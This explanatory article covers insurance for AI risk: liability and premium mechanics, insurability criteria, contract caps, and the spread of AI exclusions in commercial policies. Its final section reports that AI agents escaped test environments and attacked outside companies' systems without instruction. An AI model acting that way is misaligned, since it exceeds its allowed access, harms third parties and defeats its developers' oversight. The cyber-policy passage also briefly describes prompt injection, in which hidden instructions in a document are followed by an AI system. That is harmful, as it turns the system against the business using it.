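# Insurance for AI risk, and insurers as private regulators of AI

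## How liability insurance works and what makes a risk insurable

Insurance for AI risk covers losses that artificial intelligence systems cause to the businesses that use them or to other people. The market is young. Many insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies, while a few specialists sell policies specifically for AI failures. Some scholars and companies argue that insurers could act as private regulators of AI, because they can refuse cover or charge more when a customer takes too few precautions.

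### Who pays for a chatbot's mistake

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the airline's chatbot, a passenger could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt spent months asking for a partial refund without success.

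Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the adjudicator, Rivers (2024), found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken the reasonable care it owed its customer to make its statements accurate, and Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on the answer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from a chatbot, but Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay CAD 812.02, made up of CAD 650.88 in damages, CAD 36.14 in interest and CAD 125 in tribunal fees. Law360 reported that Air Canada said it would comply.

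The airline almost certainly could not have recovered the money it owed from an insurer. Liability policies usually carry a retention, the first part of a loss, which the insured party pays itself, and a large company's retention is far above CAD 812. If the chatbot had given the same answer to 10,000 passengers, each with Moffatt's damages, the airline would have owed CAD 6.5 million, and the wording of its policies would have mattered a good deal.

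Moffatt's claim was a third-party loss, meaning the business owed money to an outsider. Liability insurance covers such claims. First-party insurance covers the insured business's own losses, such as income lost while its systems are down.

A liability insurer often has a duty to defend the policyholder as well as to pay damages. When a third party sues and the allegations could fall within the policy, the insurer must provide and pay for the defence, even if the suit turns out to be groundless. For a business facing many weak claims, this can be worth more than the promise to pay damages. In American general liability policies, the insurer usually pays defence costs on top of the policy limit, which is the most it will pay in damages. In many other policies, defence costs count toward the limit, leaving less money for the claimant.

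Large companies buy cover in layers from several insurers. For example, a business might buy $10 million of cover above a retention of $100,000, with insurer A covering the first $2 million, insurer B the next $3 million and insurer C the last $5 million. If a court awards $4.1 million against the business, the business pays $100,000, A pays its full $2 million, B pays $2 million and C pays nothing. If the award is $12 million, all three insurers pay in full, and the business pays the remaining $1.9 million on top of its retention.

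Insurers divide their own exposure in much the same way, by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer may take a fixed share of every policy, or all losses above an agreed amount. Regulators require both companies to hold capital, which is money that lets them still pay in a year when claims exceed premiums. Capacity, the total limit that insurers and reinsurers are willing to commit to a risk, therefore depends on how much capital their owners will expose to it, however strong the demand from customers.

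### The policies and the parties

No single insurance policy covers everything that can go wrong in a business, so most sizable companies hold several, each for a different kind of loss.

| Policy | What it is for | An AI loss that might fall under it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial general liability | Injury to outsiders, damage to their property, and some publishing claims such as defamation | An AI-controlled machine injures a visitor |
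| Errors and omissions | Financial harm to clients from faulty professional or technology services | A law firm files a brief with a citation that an AI system invented |
| Cyber | Data breaches and attacks on computer systems, with the costs that follow | An attacker plants false material in the documents an AI system searches |
| Directors and officers | Claims against a company's leaders over their decisions | Shareholders sue over careless oversight of an AI project |
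| Employment practices | Claims by staff and job applicants, for example for discrimination | A screening tool rejects applicants on unlawful grounds |
| Crime | Theft from the business and fraud against it | An employee sends money after a video call with a faked executive |

The boundaries are less firm than they look in a table. Leung, Zhang and colleagues point out in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) that one AI loss can be a cyber incident, a technology error, a professional failure or a crime, depending on which cause in the chain one picks. A faked executive on a video call could lead to a claim under a crime policy or a cyber policy. The payout then depends on the policy's exact wording, the retention, any exclusions, and any sublimit, which is a smaller cap inside the main limit for one type of loss.

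Insuring an AI system involves several parties. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the most capable general-purpose models. A deployer builds one of these models, or a simpler system, into its own products or operations, as Air Canada did with its chatbot. The deployer's broker looks for insurers and negotiates terms; Aon is among the largest brokers. The insurer's underwriters decide whether to cover the customer, on what conditions and at what price, and reinsurers decide how much of the insurer's exposure to share.

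Few American insurers write their standard policies from scratch. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, publishes model wording that much of the market uses, so one new ISO form can change coverage for many businesses. Insurers file their wording with regulators in each state. These regulators oversee solvency and consumer protection but do not generally direct which risks an insurer takes on, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper's sponsor, Fathom, promotes licensed AI verifiers, and the paper recommends that governments license them.

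### What goes into a premium

In outline, an insurer arrives at a price by adding three amounts:

Premium = expected loss + expenses + a charge for uncertainty and capital

Suppose that 1,000 similar businesses each buy cover for mistakes by their customer-service chatbots. In an average year, 2 percent of the businesses make a claim, and the average claim costs the insurer $150,000 after the retention. The expected loss on each policy is 0.02 × $150,000, or $3,000. Commissions, staff and checking applications add $1,200. The insurer also holds $8,000 of capital for each policy, and its owners want a return of 10 percent a year on that money, which adds $800. Together, these amounts make a premium of $5,000.

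Both sides gain from this because of pooling. A single business faces a small chance of a loss that could ruin it. The insurer expects about 20 claims a year, and if the losses are independent of one another, the number will fall between 16 and 24 in roughly two years out of three. (A fault in one AI model that many of the customers share would break that assumption.)

For a new technology, the 2 percent estimate is the least reliable figure in this calculation. If the true rate is 4 percent, the expected loss is $6,000 and the premium does not even cover the claims. An insurer that thinks the two rates are equally likely has to base its premium on an expected loss of $4,500 instead of $3,000, and will probably hold more capital too. Uncertainty about the rate can by itself make cover expensive, even if the risk later turns out to be modest.

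The customer's own behaviour also affects the price. Moral hazard means that insured customers have less reason to take care, because someone else pays for their losses. A company with full cover for chatbot errors gains less from testing its chatbot. Retentions reduce this problem by making the company pay part of every loss, and an insurer can also make testing a condition of cover.

Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most insurance when the insurer cannot tell customers apart. Suppose half the businesses in a market have an expected loss of $1,000 and the other half $5,000. The insurer must charge everyone at least $3,000 to cover its expected losses. The lower-risk businesses find this too expensive and leave, so at that price the insurer loses an average of $2,000 on each remaining customer. If it raises the price to $5,000, it insures only the higher-risk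 businesses.

There is some evidence of adverse selection in insurance for AI risk, but it is weaker than it looks. For *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90 percent saw a need for cover against the risks of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it. Demand was higher among firms that used the technology often or had already suffered a severe failure, which Jia, Eling and Wang interpret as a sign of possible adverse selection. But heavy users have more to insure, and an insurer that can see the heavy use can charge for it. Adverse selection in the strict sense requires a difference in risk that the insurer cannot see, which a survey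 of buyers does not measure. People who say they would pay for cover also may not buy it. The study was published by the Geneva Association, a body of insurance chief executives, who have an interest in a new line of business.

### Berliner's criteria and generative AI

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published *Limits of Insurability of Risks*, which set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Five are actuarial, two concern the market and two concern society. In October 2025 Jia and colleagues applied the criteria to generative AI and rated each one green (minimal challenges), yellow (some challenges) or red (a "violation of insurability under traditional insurance models").

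| Criterion | What it requires | The finding for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses happen by chance, in a pattern the insurer can identify | Without systematic checks on outputs, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the worst case | **Red.** Faulty code or errors in health care or finance could cause very large losses |
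| Average loss amount | The typical loss is moderate | **Red.** Misinformation and regulatory fines could make single incidents costly |
| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate, across many similar customers | Data are scarce and uses vary widely, though frequency should suffice in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The customer does not know far more about the risk than the insurer | **Red.** Insurers struggle to verify AI systems and the controls around them |
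| Adequate premiums | The price covers costs and customers can afford it | Extra charges for uncertainty may shut out smaller businesses |
| Acceptable limits | Limits are high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable to policymakers |
| Legal permissibility | Cover complies with the law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

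The criteria rated red are all actuarial. CSIS counts five yellow ratings, including those for affordability, limits, ethical concerns and legal uncertainty, and one green. Its key judgments list loss frequency instead of average loss among the outright failures. This is a mistake, because Jia and colleagues name maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the criteria that stand out.

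The verdict on maximum loss needs some care, because an insurer can always cap what it pays on a single policy by setting a limit. But these limits don't cap the number of policies that suffer a loss at once. Leung and colleagues make this difficulty explicit in their shorter version of Berliner's list by treating the independence of losses as a separate criterion.

CSIS concludes that the average loss from generative AI is too uncertain for a premium to be more than a guess. It compares the CAD 812 in the Air Canada case with a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, which followed a deepfake of its executives, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. CSIS attributes the whole range to systems that confidently generate false content, which is hard to accept because Arup was the victim of a fraud and the Anthropic case was about copyright. An underwriter would treat these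 as separate risks under separate policies. The range therefore suggests that "generative AI" is too broad a class to price. It is weaker evidence that no part of that class has a stable average loss.

Information asymmetry is the best supported of the red verdicts. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the London insurance market in mid-2025 and reported, as quoted by CSIS, that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data", because insurers collect little information about how their customers use AI. In a contribution to the study by Jia and colleagues, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine writes that insurers can often judge a company's exposure to hackers from public data, whereas AI systems sit mostly inside the company, and faults such as bias or invented facts come from the product itself. Jia and colleagues suggest that insurers could require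 model audits, outside certification and incident reports as terms of cover, but Asaka responds that certification for AI systems is not yet established.

Insurers may still sell cover for a risk with a red mark. Jia and colleagues call their scoring inherently subjective and offer it as a basis for discussion, and they describe several AI policies already on sale. They also judge that older AI, which classifies or forecasts within a narrow task, meets most of Berliner's criteria fairly well. Cyber insurance is a useful precedent. In *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2014) applied the same nine criteria to hacking and system failures and found that the main difficulties were randomness, information asymmetry and cover limits, which were then about $50 million. Only about 6 percent of American companies had cyber cover at the time, but the market later matured. The average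 cyber loss had also been falling, which Biener and colleagues took as a sign that companies were protecting themselves better. This difference makes the precedent less encouraging for AI.

Whether an AI risk is insurable therefore depends largely on the type of loss. The consultancy Privcore divides the harms of generative AI into four categories by the number of claims, their size and their correlation. It thinks insurers can very likely cover two of them and expects cover for a third to be less affordable. Only the worst category, with many large and closely correlated claims, may fail Berliner's test.

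## How liability rules create or weaken demand for AI insurance

A business has no reason to buy liability insurance for a loss unless a court could make it pay, even if insurers could easily price that loss. The standard American general liability policy covers sums that the policyholder becomes "legally obligated to pay as damages". When an AI system harms people who have no legal claim, they bear the loss themselves, and the business that ran the system has no liability to insure.

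Software companies were nearly immune from liability for decades. Their licences disclaim most liability, and American courts seldom allow a negligence claim between strangers for purely financial loss. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that AI may end this near-immunity.

Businesses also buy liability cover because their customers insist on it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) writes that AI developers practically need general liability and cyber policies to win large companies as clients. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. This pressure from clients creates demand for a policy, but not necessarily for a high limit or for wording that covers AI losses.

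### Negligence, strict liability and unsettled law

Under negligence law, a person who suffers harm must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* explains that some claims need no proof of fault. Under this rule, called strict liability, even a careful defendant pays for the harm.

Suppose a business runs an AI system that has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. Under strict liability, its expected damages are $200,000 a year. Under negligence, it pays only if a court finds that it was careless. If that happens in one case out of four, the expected damages fall to $50,000. The business still has a reason to insure, because a liability policy usually pays for its legal defence even if it was careful.

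Risk is easier to price under strict liability because the insurer only has to estimate how often harm occurs and how large it is. Under negligence, it must also predict what courts will regard as reasonable care. Motor insurers can draw on a century of verdicts about drivers, but there are very few verdicts about AI developers. If the insurer knows the technical risk exactly but thinks anywhere from 10 to 90 percent of claims could succeed, the expected damages in the example range from $20,000 to $180,000.

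Unsettled law can also prevent a sale that would suit both sides. A business that expects to win nine cases out of ten values cover for damages at about $20,000, but an insurer that expects the business to lose half of them must charge at least $100,000.

Stricter liability would increase demand for insurance but not necessarily supply, because insurers would face more claims and might withdraw if awards were hard to predict. Scholars disagree about which standard suits AI. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence for developing and releasing foundation models. A post from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that liability can produce the best level of precaution, not just a reasonable one, even while experts disagree about the risks. This argument fits strict liability better than negligence, because a developer that pays only when it is careless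 can stop at the level of care the courts accept, while one that pays for every accident gains, as does its insurer, from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Trout also thinks liability without fault suits insurers that try to reduce harm. Under a fault rule, an insurer can cut its claims costs by helping customers win in court, which doesn't prevent accidents.

### The judgment-proof problem

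Liability gives a company a reason to take care only up to the amount it can pay. A company is judgment-proof if a court could award more in damages than the company has, and even a large company can be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets faces a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected payment is 0.01 × $10 billion, or $0.1 billion. A precaution that costs $0.3 billion and halves the chance of the disaster would prevent $0.5 billion of expected harm, so society gains if the developer buys it. But it would save the developer only $0.05 billion, so a developer that considers only its own finances will not buy it.

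Insurance can change this result because the developer pays the premium whether or not the disaster happens. The table's figures are for an insurer that charges a premium equal to its expected loss, checks whether the developer has taken the precaution, and halves the premium if it has.

| Policy limit | Most that victims can collect | Developer's expected cost without the precaution | What the precaution saves the developer |
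|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $0.10 billion | $0.05 billion |
| $10 billion | $20 billion | $0.20 billion | $0.10 billion |
| $20 billion | $30 billion | $0.30 billion | $0.15 billion |
| $50 billion | $60 billion | $0.60 billion | $0.30 billion |

The precaution saves the developer as much as it costs only when the insurance limit reaches $50 billion, five times the developer's assets. This example assumes that victims can collect both the insurance money and everything the developer owns. If a law capped the developer's liability at the amount of its insurance, victims could collect only the insurance money. The limit would then have to exceed $10 billion, the value of the developer's assets, to give the developer more reason to take care than it had without insurance.

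A judgment-proof developer has little reason to buy such a policy voluntarily. A $20 billion limit would cost it $200 million a year, and a $100 billion disaster would still take all its assets. The insurance payout would go to the victims. Trout therefore expects these companies to buy such insurance only if the law requires it.

Trout cites evidence of this problem from research on environmental harm, including a 1990 study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, who found that American companies had moved hazardous work into small firms with few assets. A frontier developer could in principle do the same by putting a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets.

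However, safety spending costs a judgment-proof company slightly less than it appears to, because the company would have lost that money anyway if it went bankrupt. Trout, following the economist Steven Shavell, notes that this discount matters less when the disaster is unlikely. In the example, it is worth about $1.5 million on a precaution costing $300 million.

Whether AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover in total, and asks which developers could pay that much themselves. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025, so insurance would change little for them. Trout expects insurance to work reliably for smaller developers. Anthropic was among the smaller developers in that comparison, with annualised revenue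 of about $2 billion, but those figures are now far out of date.

The $20 billion test reflects how much insurers can pay, which may be far less than the harm an AI system could cause. A $1 trillion disaster would exceed the net assets Trout reports for any of these companies, and a $20 billion policy would hardly change their incentives. Insurance therefore helps most when a developer has few assets and could cause losses in the billions of dollars.

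Some lawyers would make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that nobody can hold a developer liable after an uninsurable catastrophe, so courts should hold it liable for creating the risk. They could do this when a system causes a smaller harm that reveals the larger danger. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* similarly recommends wider use of punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. Neither proposal would necessarily create much demand for insurance, because some states, including California and New York, bar insurers from paying punitive damages.

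### How contracts leave deployers exposed

In many AI losses, a deployer owes money to its own customers and wants to recover it from the developer, but its contract with the developer usually prevents this. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap OpenAI's total liability at what the business customer paid in the twelve months before the event, and reports that Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms. These contracts also typically contain no warranty of the model's performance.

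Suppose a company pays $200,000 a year for a model and builds a financial advice tool on it. The tool makes an error, and the company owes its clients $5 million. The company can recover at most $200,000 from the developer, even if the error came entirely from the model, so the company or its insurer must pay the remaining $4.8 million.

The cap also raises the price of the deployer's insurance. An insurer that pays a claim normally takes over its customer's right to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. It gets no better rights than the customer had, so in the example it can recover no more than $200,000 from the developer. An underwriter pricing a deployer's insurance therefore has to read the deployer's contract with the developer as well as test the deployer's controls.

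Several developers make an exception for copyright and similar claims against their customers, which they promise to pay. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public disclosed indemnities without a cap. According to CSIS, the infringement promises do not cover bodily injury, defamation, employment discrimination, fraud or regulatory penalties, which remain subject to the twelve-month cap.

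CSIS reports that even large companies often have to accept such terms because they have only a few frontier developers to buy from. Small deployers have less bargaining power and less money to absorb a loss. CSIS cites a December 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute study of British liability contracts that found the same pattern.

A liability cap does not bind people who never agreed to it, so CSIS's conclusion that the remaining losses fall on deployers and consumers is only partly true. A patient injured by a hospital's AI tool, for example, has not agreed to any cap and may be able to sue the model's developer directly. The developer therefore needs less cover against claims from its customers but still needs cover against claims from outsiders.

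In *Mobley v. Workday*, a class action over alleged discrimination by hiring software, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplied the screening software, instead of the employers that deployed it and rejected him. CSIS nonetheless describes the lawsuit as a test case for deployers. Both deployers and their suppliers therefore have reason to insure against such a claim, and an insurer cannot assume that the company closest to the victim will be the one that pays.

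### American and European law at the end of 2026

American law has not settled how developers and deployers should share losses from AI. Congress could remove much of the developers' demand for insurance by shielding them from lawsuits. Hyperdimensional lists precedents, including liability waivers for COVID vaccines, rocket launches and internet platforms.

In October 2026 the Trump administration was presenting liability as a way to make AI safer. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, support holding developers financially responsible and argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. On October 9 the administration's AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm.

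This approach preserves the developers' reason to buy cover but does little to help insurers price it. Few precedents establish whether the developer or the user pays when an AI agent causes harm, or how careful a developer has to be. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do. An insurer could collect premiums for years before a court decides which of its customers was liable.

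In October 2026, after a draft of Anthropic's proposed federal safety bill leaked, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that the text "preserves the role of state common law on liability" (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He added that the bill's risk threshold would not absolve companies of liability. Under such a bill, insurers would still have to follow court decisions in each state.

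In November, Anthropic's chief executive set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace of development. None is a liability rule, but the first three could affect insurance. Written assessments and outside audits would give underwriters information they now lack and give claimants evidence of what a developer knew before an accident.

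The European Union has taken a stricter approach to injuries but leaves most financial losses to national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI output that led to the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Fault-based claims therefore remain under 27 sets of national rules, and an insurer that sells across the EU has to price the risk under each set.

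The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person injured by a defective AI system must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Contract terms cannot limit what the maker owes the injured person.

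Software companies may need a different kind of policy as a result. Many rely on errors and omissions policies, which commonly exclude bodily injury, so a physical injury claim could fall outside their main cover. The new directive also removes an option that let countries cap a maker's total liability for injuries from identical products with the same defect, at no less than €70 million. An insurer covering a widely used AI system must therefore rely on its own policy limit to contain the loss.

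The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. A European passenger who relied on an airline chatbot's wrong answer, as Jake Moffatt did, would still have to bring a claim under national law. The same is true of most businesses that lose money because of an AI system's mistake.

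## Silent cover and AI exclusions in existing policies

A business that owes money after an AI failure will often claim on a policy whose wording predates generative AI. It can cover the loss without mentioning AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to remove this cover.

### How an old policy comes to cover AI

A general liability policy covers injury and property damage from accidents in general, and then lists exceptions. Suppose a warehouse company bought such a policy in 2021 and later installed robots that run on a generative model. If a robot injures a courier, the insurer has to pay, because the injury was an accident and none of the exceptions concerns AI. Coverage lawyers call this silent AI cover. According to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, ordinary policies covered AI losses in this way for most of the time that AI was spreading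 through business.

A policy's silence on AI helps the customer less when the policy covers only listed events. Many cyber policies cover losses from unauthorised access to a computer system. An attacker may hide instructions in a document that a company's AI system then reads and follows. Leung and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether this counts as unauthorised access, because the attacker never logged in. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) finds similar ambiguity in professional indemnity, employment practices, product liability, and directors and officers policies.

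Insurers collect no extra premium for silent cover. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 general liability policies at $2,000 each, and its customers' use of AI adds a 1-in-1,000 chance per policy each year of a $500,000 injury claim. Expected claims rise by $500 per policy, or $5 million in total, while premiums stay at $20 million. The true increase could be smaller, because AI often replaces people who also make mistakes. A robot that injures fewer couriers than the forklift driver it replaced would save the insurer money. But an insurer that does not record which claims involve AI cannot tell whether the technology is raising or lowering its losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) counts this missed chance to learn among the main drawbacks of silent cover.

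Their report, which AIUC led and released in July 2026, also contains a much-repeated estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision, was in silent cover as of March 2026. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* presents this as a finding by AIUC, but the report cites a fact sheet from the broker Aon and does not explain how the figure was calculated. "Exposure" could mean the number of policies, their limits or their expected losses, and each would produce a different percentage. In the same passage, Trout and colleagues quote the view that many insurers do not know their exposure because they have no data. Most exposure is plausibly silent, since few policies mention AI, but the 90 percent figure has little visible support.

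### What the exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) published six AI exclusion forms in July 2025, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). Three forms for general liability cover became available in January 2026. Each is an endorsement, an amendment that an insurer can choose to attach to a policy. The table follows the description that Verisk, ISO's parent company, gave for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

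| Form | What it removes if the loss arises out of generative AI | A claim it could remove |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) | An AI-controlled machine injures a visitor |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advertisement defames a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products already sold and work already finished | A part that an engineer designed with AI fails and injures its buyer |

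None of these forms would have changed the result for Air Canada. Jake Moffatt lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, and general liability policies do not usually cover purely financial losses.

The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can "create content or responses". Trout and colleagues consider this definition workable for an exclusion but object that it groups systems that only return text with agents that act. An insurer could not use this definition alone to exclude agents while still covering text generators.

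It is also unclear how far the definition extends to older kinds of AI. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line that passes a whole run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims. Insurers have good reason to worry about such losses, but the camera only sorts goods into acceptable and defective, so a court would have to decide whether "acceptable" is a response that the system creates.

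The phrase "arising out of" determines how close the link between the AI and the loss must be. Courts in many American states require only some causal connection, a weaker link than a negligence claim requires. Suppose a contractor uses AI to estimate the materials for a balcony. If the estimate leaves out some bolts and the railing falls on someone, the injury probably arises out of AI, even though people did all the building. If a worker on the same job drops a hammer on a passer-by, the estimate did not contribute to the injury.

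Rosanes suggests that a contractor who used AI for one estimate could find a later claim on the project excluded. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, the insurance marketplace whose data the article uses, adds that the AI work must have contributed to the claim for the exclusion to apply. The insurer also normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the customer's favour. These rules protect the contractor in the hammer case but may not help in the railing case.

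W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has filed a much broader exclusion. According to CSIS, it removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even if the AI is only one component of a product or service. Leung and colleagues list one Berkley form for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies, and a separate filing for general liability and other lines. Word processors and email programs now incorporate AI, so the exclusion, read literally, could remove most of an accounting firm's professional cover.

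The word "alleged" matters because an insurer's duty to defend usually depends on what the claimant alleges. This normally helps the customer, but under Berkley's wording it could hurt them. If a patient sues a clinic over a wrong dose and mistakenly alleges that AI chose it, the insurer could refuse to defend the clinic before anyone has established whether the clinic used AI. A claimant who wants the insurer to pay therefore has a reason to leave AI out of the complaint, although that is hard to do when the claim rests entirely on the AI's mistake.

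Some policies for architects and engineers now exclude AI-generated specifications, code and drawings. Leung and colleagues report that these exclusions cite Stanford research in which AI systems invented facts at rates of 20 to 33 percent and 58 to 88 percent. That research tested legal and general-purpose AI, so it is weak evidence of error rates in structural drawings.

Insurers can also reduce AI cover without excluding it. CSIS reports that some cyber and errors and omissions policies apply a sublimit to AI losses. A business with a $10 million policy and a $250,000 AI sublimit would recover at most $250,000 of a $3 million AI loss.

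### Filing an exclusion and using it

A published exclusion must go through several steps before it leads to an unpaid claim. An insurer usually files the exclusion form with a state regulator, and the form then takes effect in that state. An underwriter must attach it to a customer's policy, usually at the annual renewal. After a loss, the insurer must invoke the exclusion, and a court may have to uphold it. Most available figures cover only the filing and approval of forms.

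Trades Coverage has the largest count, with 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Rosanes reports that 2,369 of these records, or 58 percent, were already in force, and that new supporting filings peaked at 413 a month by February. About 97 percent of the records concerned types of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

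The 4,078 records are filings, not policies, despite the headline of a later article, Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026). An insurer that files one form in every state creates dozens of records. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026. If 60 insurers had filed all the records, each would average about 68, or slightly more than one per jurisdiction. One record might apply to 100,000 policies or to none. The records also omit many exclusions in the surplus lines market, where specialist insurers cover unusual risks and generally do not have to file their wording.

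CSIS cites an April 2026 report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI losses. Regulators are therefore not a serious obstacle to exclusions, but the approval rate does not measure how often insurers use them. AIG, for example, filed an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Jergler in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

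Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Jergler that she expects insurers to adopt AI exclusions quickly. But she also said that a broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive when every business uses AI, and that some insurers may prefer to charge more instead. Aon says insurers apply exclusions case by case, according to TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises*. In October, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reported that brokers were urging businesses to check whether they still had cover.

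### Two attempts to map the gaps

Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions to work out which AI losses insurers cover. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public documents, with AI models helping to find and check sources. When the coders could not agree, they chose the more cautious code.

| Code | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
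|---|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| Not applicable or no public position | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The choice of products strongly affects the table's apparent finding that insurers cover more AI losses than they exclude. Of the 26 columns, 14 are products that offer AI cover, six are traditional types of policy and six are exclusions. A small specialist's policy counts as much as the whole market for standard cyber insurance. The coders also accepted marketing pages as evidence of cover, so Leung and colleagues call the number of covered combinations an upper bound.

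Berkley's form excludes 39 of the 55 threats, while the ISO forms exclude only three. Much of this difference arises because the coders counted only threats that the ISO definition directly captures. Leung and colleagues expect the ISO forms to exclude more in practice if courts read "arising out of" broadly. Their clearest finding about a single threat is that no product expressly covers employees' use of AI tools without permission, and several exclusions apply to it.

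The study of generative AI by Jia and colleagues contains a simpler matrix, adapted from work by Aon, that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of corporate insurance. CSIS counts 13 of the 112 cells as "available", nine as "limited" and 90 as "excluded", and wrongly treats the matrix as evidence that insurers are retreating. Each type of policy covers only certain kinds of loss, so a crime policy would not pay for an injury even if no AI were involved. Even if each of the 14 risks were fully covered by exactly one type of policy, 98 of the 112 cells, or 88 percent, would still show no cover.

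The matrix also appeared in October 2025, before insurers could use the ISO forms, so it cannot show their effect. Its rows, which are more informative than its total, show that cover was still available for injury and property damage under general liability and product liability policies, for privacy breaches under cyber policies, and for discrimination claims under employment practices policies. Some AI risks were not covered by any of the eight policy types.

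### When a model under test enters another company's systems

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside companies' systems without being instructed to. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) describes the incidents as part of a wider problem in applying traditional policy definitions to agents.

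Suppose such an intrusion costs an outside company $2 million for investigation and repairs and $1 million in lost income. The table shows how common types of policy might apply, although coverage in a real case would depend on the policy's exact wording.

| Policy | Would it pay? | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Outside company's cyber policy | Probably, for the company's own costs and lost income | Whether the wording requires a human intruder |
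| Developer's cyber policy | Possibly, if the outside company sues | Whether the escape was a failure of the developer's security |
| Developer's general liability policy | Probably not, since standard wording does not treat data as tangible property | If the intrusion caused physical harm, CG 40 47 could exclude it |
| Developer's errors and omissions policy | Doubtful, since the outside company was not a client | Whether an internal test counts as a professional service |
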